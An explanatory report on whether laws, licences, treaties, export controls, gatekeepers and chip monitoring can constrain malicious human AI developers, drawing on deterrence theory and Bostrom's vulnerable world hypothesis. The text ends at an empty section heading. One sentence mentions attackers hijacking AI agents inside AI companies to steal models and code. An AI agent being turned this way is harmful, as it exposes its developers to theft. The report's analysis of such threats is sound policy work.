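# Can governance agencies constrain malicious AI developers?

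## What the claim says and what it is set against

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures pass laws, agencies apply them, and some writers also want an international body to police a treaty. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of the three state laws, finds that they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Such laws require a developer to come forward, write documents and report its own accidents.

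Critics of these laws object that someone who means harm will ignore them, so agencies, licences and treaties bind only developers who were already willing to comply.

In this report, a bad actor is a person, group, company or state that intends harm or knowingly breaks a rule meant to prevent it. A malicious developer is a bad actor who builds, trains or modifies an AI system, rather than only using someone else's.

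### What a malicious developer needs

A current AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. The processing power this takes is called compute. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months in data centres. Running a trained model takes far less compute, and small models can run on a laptop.

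How much a developer can control the use of its AI model depends a lot on who holds the weights. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can watch what customers do, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter it, offline if they like. Its maker can do none of those things and "can't control what someone else uses it for", as *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* puts it. These free models are also getting better. In July 2026, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* described China's as catching up.

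A malicious developer can train a model from scratch with a great deal of compute, alter an open-weight model with a little further training, or steal a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers may hijack AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside AI companies and use them to steal the companies' models and code.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the pessimistic argument runs like this:

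1. Some people, groups, companies or states want to build or alter AI systems to do harm, or will knowingly break the rules against it.
2. Licences, reporting duties and treaties work on a developer only if that developer comes forward and follows them.
3. A developer who means harm will not.
4. That developer can get compute, know-how and a starting model without help from anyone who would refuse or report the request.
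5. Nobody outside the project can see it in time to stop it.
6. So agencies, licences and treaties do not constrain malicious developers.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but they show only that self-reporting fails against people who do not report themselves. To reach the conclusion, the pessimist also needs the claims about supply and visibility in steps 4 and 5, which are factual and may hold for one developer but not another. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* supports the supply claim, arguing that the economics of development have shifted and that more actors, including potential adversaries, can now build advanced systems with relatively few resources.

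Writers who make the argument also tend to slide between three conclusions of very different strength.

The no-effect version holds that institutions cannot affect bad actors at all. It depends on every step above, and few people defend it explicitly. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came close in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), where he called deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. But he wrote that very little could be done about it "until" the law recognises creating such AI as a crime, which implies that criminal law has some effect.

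The narrower, willing-only version is that compliance-based rules bind only those who choose to comply. It leaves open whether some other measure would work. Byrd (2024) argues in *A+AI* that licensing and moratoriums are unlikely to accomplish much, "particularly since bad actors can ignore them". Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Opensource AI* makes the same point about the licence terms of freely available models, arguing that states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law do not care what those terms permit.

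The backfire version of the claim holds that the rules leave the world worse off because they handicap the people who obey them. This needs an extra premise, that the harm to compliant developers outweighs whatever safety the rules add. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned of "a cure which is worse than the disease". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake because it invests in AI start-ups, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that compliance regimes for model-building would burden small companies and would not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud. The EU's duty to label AI-generated content is a concrete case. Masnick, writing in Techdirt in August 2026 after Anthropic explained how it watermarks its model's text, complained that the burden falls most heavily on people who use the tools properly.

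These writers show that rules burden honest people, but not that the burdens outweigh the benefits. An academic study reported in PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) goes further, finding that weak regulation can produce worse safety outcomes than none, though the finding applies only to weak rules. An essay in Lawfare on competition with China treats the fear of "unilateral disarmament" through domestic regulation as a fallacy, but grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid and entrench established firms.

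Some replies to the pessimists don't address malicious developers. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* answers the belief that AI law is impossible by pointing out that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have passed AI laws. This shows that governments can legislate, but not whether a malicious developer would obey.

### The missing signatory and the missing inspector

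In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. They followed the practice of security researchers, who publish attacks so that others can build defences. They listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might do it: militaries, governments, corporations, would-be world conquerors, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking death, psychopaths seeking fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who would create a problem to keep themselves employed.

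Pistono and Yampolskiy then imagined an institution that might stop such a project, a global board of experts that reviews AI research proposals and is backed by a treaty. A group that wanted to build a malevolent system would try to prevent the board's creation, for instance by spreading doubt about whether the danger is real. If that failed, it could use bribery, threats or promises of greatness to persuade a single government, preferably of a very small state, to stay out of the treaty. The group would need only one such government, and they think it reasonable to assume that somebody would find one, given how many governments there are.

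Pistono and Yampolskiy's argument about treaties is plausible, though it rests on reasoning about human weakness and they offer no actual case. It also shows less than it seems to, because a developer who planned to train a large model in a willing microstate would escape the treaty but still have to bring in chips, electricity and engineers from countries that had signed it. The loophole matters much more if the project is a modest alteration of an open-weight model, but then the developer hardly needs a friendly government. Pistono and Yampolskiy were torn about openness. They wrote that closed software lets a malicious group work in near-total obscurity, while open code lets less skilled people turn a safe product into a harmful one, and that they did not know how to prevent that.

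Their paper also concedes that an oversight board would "at the very least slow down" the creation of an uncontrolled general AI, though the board would very probably not stop it. And a malicious group would have no reason to block an institution that could not affect it.

Yampolskiy has since come to favour the strictest rule available, a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He called for one in September on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), with the United States and China pressing the leading laboratories to stop together. In an April interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called "if we don't do it, the Chinese will" the dumbest argument ever and said he suspected that China would hold back if America signalled that it was not racing. This can be reconciled with his older worry about the one missing signatory, because he believes that only the United States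 and China can currently train such systems, so only their signatures matter for now. But when his host raised local opposition to American data centres, he replied that "it's a big planet" and that other places would gladly take the jobs.

Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, makes the fullest recent case for pessimism in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can visit facilities and count material, and argues that AI development gives them nothing to inspect. A data centre that trains a language model, he says, differs only in degree from one that handles advertising or weather forecasts. He writes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". He adds that the methods are in the open literature and that people can copy weight files in seconds and send them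 anywhere.

He adds that states act out of self-interest and keep agreements when doing so demands little of them. Open societies would visibly comply with an AI treaty, while authoritarian states with secret programmes could choose whether to comply. The treaty would therefore fail to constrain the actors of greatest concern while constraining their competitors. He also doubts that regulators could supervise AI companies the way they supervise banks. A bank has to accept supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its model.

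A developer who uses a cloud account and a credit card relies on a cloud company and a bank. Both are gatekeepers, meaning third parties that can refuse the cooperation a bad actor needs, but Koonin does not discuss what they could see or stop. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines, which is well short of the frontier, and he notes that only a few private companies dominate frontier development. The argument that there is nothing to inspect is probably strongest for small models and altered ones.

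Koonin accepts that governance can have some effect. He says domestic oversight can create transparency and accountability for developers within a country's reach. He would require frontier laboratories operating in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which a designated government body could inspect in confidence. He sees merit in examiners who can demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, though he warns that documentation duties can turn into "compliance theater". He also wants narrow international agreements on uses such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, modelled on the screening of DNA orders, where the companies that make DNA act as gatekeepers.

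### Who is doing the ignoring

Much of Koonin's argument concerns rival states, which are not necessarily bad actors, since a government that never accepted a rule does not break it. Byrd sorts people by motivation and resources into three groups: highly motivated bad actors with serious backing, bad actors who lack one or the other, and well-meaning people who don't know better. He says penalties and disclosure duties won't work on the North Korean government, but he also says, without giving data, that most threats come from the other two groups, and that dealing with those would let the authorities concentrate on the hard cases. How much people depend on others matters at least as much as motivation and resources to whether they can be controlled.

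| Bad actor | Aim | Resources | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminals | Money | Small to middling, with exceptions | Makers of existing models, web hosts, payment services |
| Firms that evade rules | Revenue, a lead over rivals | Large | Chip and cloud suppliers, investors, staff, customers |
| Lone individuals and cults | Revenge, fame, death, a prophecy | Usually small | Makers of existing models, sellers of ordinary hardware |
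| States | Power over rivals or over their own people | Largest | Foreign chipmakers, unless they can make their own |

"Ignoring an institution" means something different in each row. A criminal who uses AI for fraud is already breaking the law and hiding from the police, so lacking a permit as well changes little for him. But he still has to get paid, and he wants the scheme to stay profitable.

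A firm with offices and a payroll can rarely ignore a regulator outright, so it evades the rules instead. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* describes developers who find safety audits too burdensome and move their work to a laxer country, until avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. Another essay in Lawfare compares this to offshore finance, where jurisdictions compete for investors by loosening their rules. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models the interaction between governments and companies as a game in which adapting the product is only one of the company's options. A firm can also stay where it is and comply only on paper.

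A lone individual or a cult may never come into contact with an agency. There is no company to register and often nothing to fine, and some of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list want to die, so punishment would do little to deter them. Lone individuals and cults are also the least able to train a large model by themselves.

A government can decline to sign a treaty, or sign it and cheat. It writes the rules inside its own borders, and another country's licensing agency has no authority over it, so other countries can pressure it only through trade, diplomacy or force.

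### Four responses

Governments have four main kinds of response, and each needs different things to work on someone who won't cooperate.

Compliance-based rules work mainly because the regulated party identifies itself, reports and follows them. The three American state laws are of this kind, and so is the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, whatever their models or uses. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulation mainly requires the regulated entity to govern itself properly, and this self-governance can become a performance. The paper also notes that better internal governance produces more detailed evidence for holding the company liable, which creates a perverse incentive.

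*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that rules on development probably need the support of most, if not all, leading developers, and that the falling cost of compute keeps increasing the number of developers to govern. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* points out that a licence for big models would miss the many smaller ones. Such rules can work against a malicious developer only indirectly, by binding somebody else who does comply. For example, a know-your-customer check requires a seller to establish who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. The buyer may lie, but the seller has a reason to comply because it could lose its business.

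Enforcement means finding violators and acting against them through investigation, fines, seizure or prosecution. It does not require anyone to have registered. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of relying on use-based rules alone, but treats prosecuting plainly malicious uses under existing law as something few would dispute. Enforcement works only if the authorities detect the offence, can identify and reach a suspect, and the suspect has something they mind losing. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, uses the term "governance reach" for the practical capacity to make and enforce rules over the main developers. Theories of deterrence address whether the threat of punishment prevents the act.

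An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. It relies on the seller rather than on the goodwill of the final user, who may be a hostile state. It also relies on there being few other sellers and on knowing where the goods end up, since a buyer in a permitted country can pass them on, as smugglers of AI chips have done. The Atlantic Council points out that a restricted Chinese parent company can also obtain access legally, through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore, because current US rules on AI do not restrict subsidiaries.

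Monitoring means collecting information about goods, facilities or use in a way that does not depend on the honesty of the party being watched. Satellite images of data centres and a cloud company's own usage records would both count. Monitoring works only if the activity leaves a trace, and Koonin says AI development does not. Adam Thierer, whose views appear in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, objects instead that stopping every unpermitted developer of frontier systems would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. The amount of surveillance needed presumably depends on whether the authorities have to watch a few hundred large data centres or every laptop. Monitoring also stops nobody by itself, because someone with the power to refuse a sale, close an account or make an arrest has to act on the information.

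## What theories of deterrence and regulation predict

A law can constrain malicious developers through deterrence, which makes their projects not worth the risk, or through denial of means, which keeps something they need out of reach however they view the risk. The claim that criminals ignore laws is mostly about deterrence.

### When a crime pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

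EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on a given sum. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average outcome, so the formula simplifies to Y − pf. If he would otherwise earn nothing, he offends whenever the gain exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment.

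Suppose a firm can make $1 million by secretly training a model without the required licence, and the fine is $10 million. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm gains $500,000 on average and breaks the rule. If the chance rises to 15%, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the firm would lose $500,000 on average and complies, even though it is just as greedy as before. The break-even point is a 10% chance of punishment.

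The government could have got the same result by leaving the chance at 5% and tripling the fine to $30 million, because a risk-neutral offender cares only about the product of the two. Becker drew the awkward conclusion that the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few enormously, since catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But a fine can't take more than the offender has. If the firm has only $2 million, a 15% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $300,000, which is too little to outweigh the gain. Prison for its directors might make up the difference.

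In practice, the certainty of being caught seems to deter people much more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment deters criminals poorly when they see only a slim chance of capture. In a later chapter covering research since the 1960s, Nagin concluded that people are deterred by the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of the legal consequence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Report Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension Not Severity of Punishment*. One possible reason is that arrest itself can hurt the offender, for example through the censure of people they know.

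Becker's model fits this pattern only if offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk will accept a small chance of a severe punishment more readily than a large chance of a mild one. Early estimates Becker cited, from state data on seven felonies, were consistent with this.

Most deterrence research concerns ordinary crime, so it may not apply to AI developers. If it does, heavier penalties for unlicensed training will achieve little unless developers expect to be detected. Someone who alters an open-weight model on his own machine is unlikely to be detected at that stage. The risk may rise if he uses the model for fraud, because victims may report it.

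Becker's formula also predicts that no available penalty will deter some people. For someone who plans to die in the attack, the punishment, f, is close to zero. A fanatic may value success so highly that no punishment outweighs it, or may welcome martyrdom. For an officer in a secret state programme, the probability of conviction, p, is close to zero as long as he stays in his own country, because the government that would have to prosecute him is his employer.

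### Warnings first, then fines, then closure

Firms with offices, managers and bank accounts are easier to influence. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator should start with persuasion and get tougher only with firms that don't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most regulatory activity takes place. In their example, a firm that resists persuasion gets a warning letter, then civil fines, then a criminal prosecution. If it still refuses to comply, the regulator suspends its licence and finally revokes it.

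The strategy is a version of tit-for-tat, an idea from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. Under Scholz's assumptions, this makes cooperation the profitable choice for a firm that cares only about money.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought the strategy also suited managers who care about more than money. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in the drug, coal-mining and nursing-home industries. He often saw nursing homes spend a lot of money to comply with the law in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such managers as crooks insults them and can destroy their goodwill. Punishing first also ties inspectors up in court and leads firms to hunt for loopholes and the state to write ever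 more detailed rules to close them. But firms that care only about profit will exploit a regulator who never punishes.

The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is catastrophic will rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air. Closing a leading AI company would be harder still, so a company might reasonably doubt that a law with no other sanction would be enforced.

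Once the lesser sanctions exist, though, a drastic one may be useful even if the agency never uses it. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a cluster that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suspected that the threat kept the industries cooperative, but admitted that the data could not show which agencies achieved the most.

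Their approach can also help against firms that comply only on paper, because employees tell friendly inspectors about problems. Braithwaite found that in nearly every inspection of American and Australian nursing homes, a staff member gave the team a useful tip. A company hiding a dangerous project must also hide it from its own employees or keep them all loyal.

But a regulator can't persuade or warn someone it has never heard of. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* points out that the model assumes inspectors and citizens can usually communicate. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves accepted that the law must be able to incapacitate irrational actors as well as deter rational ones.

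The theory also becomes less reliable as the regulated party becomes more powerful. *Responsive regulation*, an overview on Braithwaite's website, acknowledges that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. Between states, the last resort may be military force. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) argued that in some important contexts the theory's predictions are false when the final sanction is violent.

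### Making other people say no

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not lead or chiefly profit from, but might have prevented. He focused on the liability of gatekeepers, which he called gatekeeper liability. This method does not need the wrongdoer's cooperation, and in most settings it supplements efforts to deter the wrongdoer directly.

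Becker's calculation then applies to the gatekeeper. Suppose a cloud company would earn $100,000 from a customer whose explanation is suspicious, and serving him carries a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the company turns him away. This holds even if the customer is a fanatic willing to die for his project, because the fine falls on the company, which doesn't share his commitment.

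But much depends on the gatekeeper's incentives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. If the suspicious customer were worth $1 million to the cloud company, the same fine at the same odds would no longer be enough.

Gatekeepers that each miss most offenders can still be useful together. Suppose a developer has to get past a chip seller, a shipping firm, a customs office, a data-centre landlord and a bank, and each has a 20% chance of detecting him. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss him is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one detects him is about 67%. If detection brings a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $2 million with one check and about $6.7 million with all five.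 A risk-neutral developer would be deterred if the expected penalty exceeded his gain.

That figure probably overstates the regime's effectiveness, since real checks are seldom independent. If all five gatekeepers rely on the same forged company registration, a forgery that fools one will fool the others, and the overall chance may be little better than 20%. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, extends Kraakman's theory to cases where one gatekeeper's power to deter depends on what the others do, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate.

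The 67% also depends on someone acting on every detection. If people act on only half of them, each check stops 10% of projects and the five together stop 41%. Some developers can also skip most of the checks. A developer who has to pass only two has a 36% chance of being detected, and one who runs a downloaded open-weight model on his own computer may face no checks.

If a refused buyer can return under another name, with the same one-in-three chance of success each time, three attempts give him about a 70% chance of getting through at least once. An arrest would end the attempts, and sellers could make each new attempt harder by sharing the names of refused customers.

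### Do criminals ignore laws?

Some people ignore the law, but that doesn't show that the law stops nobody, because the people it deterred are missing from a sample of offenders.

Studying only the firms that break a rule can make an effective rule look useless. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. So out of 100 firms, about 5 break the rule when enforcement is credible, and as many as 80 might when it isn't. Someone who studied only the 5 violators would miss the 75 firms that the rule was holding back. Bowles was generalising from one unusual wartime setting,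 and the proportions for AI developers could be very different, but it would still be a mistake to judge a rule only by the firms that break it.

The slogan also leaves out that regulation can deny people the means to do harm. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear weapons, and laws against mass murder did not deter them. Neither got a bomb, and no other non-state group is known to have had one. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that building an atomic weapon takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. That physical difficulty explains much of why non-state groups have not acquired the bomb, but Bostrom also partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states.

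### The people nothing deters

Bostrom, a philosopher who was then at Oxford, also gives the best reply to this optimism. He asks what would have happened if physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. If governments tried to keep the method secret, other scientists would rediscover it. Pieces of glass would remain for a long time even after a ban, so people would sooner or later start destroying cities.

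Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim that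 it is true.

Those varied motives include those of the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's name for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. Raising the certainty of capture, the factor in Nagin's finding, would therefore not be enough.

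Bostrom's account is more favorable to denying people the means to cause harm. He calls restricting materials and equipment a great way to reduce some threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. The compute needed to train a leading model can still be restricted to some extent, as plutonium can, but restrictions would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

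### Which harms a leaky regime can manage

Suppose laws, gatekeepers and police together block 95% of attempts to do a particular kind of harm, and the rest succeed. If 200 people try, 10 should succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. If only three people try, that chance is 14%.

The adequacy of the 95% regime depends on how much harm each successful attempt causes. If each of 200 attempts is a $1 million fraud, blocking 95% of them cuts the losses from $200 million to $10 million, which most police forces would consider an excellent result. The same regime would fail if each attempt were the release of a pathogen that could kill billions. It would have to block about 99.995% of attempts to bring the chance of even one success in 200 below 1%.

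Bostrom makes the same distinction with two imaginary weapons, each of which five semi-skilled people could build in a year. One is a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. It would make terrorism much worse, but most cities would probably survive. The other is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years after the agent's discovery, because one successful group would be enough to end it.

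So a regime that fails to stop some attempts can manage limited, recoverable harms, even when they are common, but not a catastrophe that thousands of people are able to cause. It is still worth having against catastrophes that only a handful of actors have the means to attempt, although a serious risk remains. A 14% chance of disaster across three attempts is dreadful, but without the regime all three would succeed.

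Regulation can also delay a disaster. If two groups a year make an attempt and each would otherwise succeed, the first disaster comes after about six months on average. If regulators block 95% of attempts, the average wait is ten years. Bostrom is interested in delay because he wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they protect against. He also notes that a dangerous technique may at first require specialist equipment and training. During those years, screening the staff of a few laboratories could reduce the risk considerably.

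The 95% figure is invented, and real attempts are not independent. A method that gets one person past the checks can spread to others, and a failed attempt may show the authorities which gap to close. But the arithmetic does show that the number of people able to try matters a great deal. Price and difficulty largely determine that number, so a regime that copes with a dangerous AI capability when it costs $1 billion may fail when it costs $10,000, even if the checks are no worse.

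### Watching everyone

If a catastrophic technology did become easy, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing could stabilise the situation. States would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious footage to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

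Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of such a system, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not say that anyone should build one, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on all aspects of life, and make people guarded and conventional. He also argues against waiting for proof of the threat, because it might emerge with little warning and a reliable system would take many years to build.

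Several critics think Bostrom has the balance of risks wrong. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is heading towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that universal surveillance makes totalitarianism more likely, including irreversible totalitarianism. The post rejects surveillance as things stand, but with little confidence in the argument. Maxwell Tabarrok attacked the proposal in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. When a commenter objected that Bostrom had offered only one consideration among many, Tabarrok conceded that his own language had been sloppy but still thought the narrower claim was wrong.

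In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people living under it, so expanded surveillance could produce more of the people it was meant to catch. He would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and work on deradicalisation. His main illustration is vivid but fictional, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

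Bostrom's reasoning implies that the effect on the residual would have to be very large to matter. He suggests that halving the residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many willing people a new technology would require before it devastated civilisation. Doubling the residual should then raise the risk by a similar amount. The same estimate implies that Ćirković's deradicalisation programme would have to shrink the residual many times over to achieve much.

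False alarms are a more practical difficulty. If one person in a million is a plotter and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. In the Panopticon, most of them would only have to explain themselves to an officer. But Bostrom also considers locking people up based on unreliable indicators. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, about a tenth as many as this software would flag.

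Bostrom suggests much milder measures for the harms that only some technologies make possible. Governments could, for example, limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This is Kraakman's gatekeeping, and it requires watching a few companies rather than eight billion people. It works only while the dangerous step needs something those companies control.

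Surveillance of citizens does not constrain a malicious developer that is itself a government. To constrain states, Bostrom wants effective global governance, which could forbid all of them to use a technology destructively, and he names AI among the fields that might make this necessary. Where a single release could kill billions, he considers it unacceptable for even one state to refuse to control its own population. Pistono and Yampolskiy had a similar worry about states that do not sign an agreement. Bostrom's precedent is discouraging, because both superpowers feared nuclear annihilation for decades and still managed only limited disarmament.

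## What simulations and expert forecasts say about monitoring

Gatekeepers and police can act against a malicious developer only if somebody notices the project. Most proposals for detecting such projects start with compute, and the standard argument for this approach is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. They pointed out that people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but AI chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Sastry and colleagues accepted that controls on compute would be less effective against dangerous systems that need few chips.

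This is mostly compatible with Koonin's objection that AI development gives inspectors nothing to inspect, because the two sides are talking about different things. A frontier-scale data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide, as Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Satellites can photograph the building and grid operators can measure its power consumption, but neither reveals what the chips are computing, which is Koonin's point. So most schemes for monitoring chips track things that are easier to check, such as where the chips are, how many sit together and who has them.

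### Timing a signal

American chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, can check the paperwork, but smugglers forge it. Location verification would let officials check where the chip itself is.

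The most promising method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is to time a short message, or ping, between the chip and a server:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet.
2. The chip answers with the help of a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that the answer came from that particular chip.
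3. The landmark measures how long the round trip took and converts the time into a maximum distance.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie in the area where all their circles overlap.

The conversion in the third step is simple. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of T milliseconds the signal covers at most 200 × T kilometres there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

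D = 200 × T ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on Hainan, a Chinese island nearly 2,000 km away, but it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply shows very little, because detours and congestion also delay internet traffic. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. An honest owner with a poor connection could therefore fail the test.

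IAPS also considered a stricter version, which assumes that a cheat might find a way to send signals at the speed of light in a vacuum, the physical limit of about 300 km per millisecond. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out Hainan. But chips that are where they should be would often reply too slowly to prove it. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

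GPS can locate a chip to within a few metres in good conditions, whereas pings are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km. But even an unsophisticated adversary can fake a GPS signal cheaply, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. The imprecision of pings matters little for telling whether a chip is in Japan or China, but it matters more near a border. For example, Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland.

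How well pings work also depends on who is cheating. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they can spend and how much they mind getting caught. A large American technology company would gain little by lying and has a lot to lose, so basic security is enough. A shell company with ties to a hostile government may spend heavily to deceive the system but still wants to stay hidden. An intelligence agency may not care whether anyone discovers the deception, so only provably secure technology would be adequate against it. IAPS expects pings to dissuade most adversaries from trying, and thinks a central register of chips would probably make large-scale deception impractical for nearly everyone except states. These are expert judgements that nobody has yet tested on real smugglers.

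Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100 chip. They also note that a chip can't respond to a ping during shipping or storage, so the system would miss a diversion at those stages until somebody installed and connected the chip and it responded. Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add location verification to many chips already in use, which leaves a gap for as long as those chips remain useful.

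When a chip stops responding, investigators have a lead but don't know where the chip is. If only one chip in a thousand stops responding, it has probably broken, but if a whole shipment never responds, investigators should visit the buyer.

### Pings against inspectors

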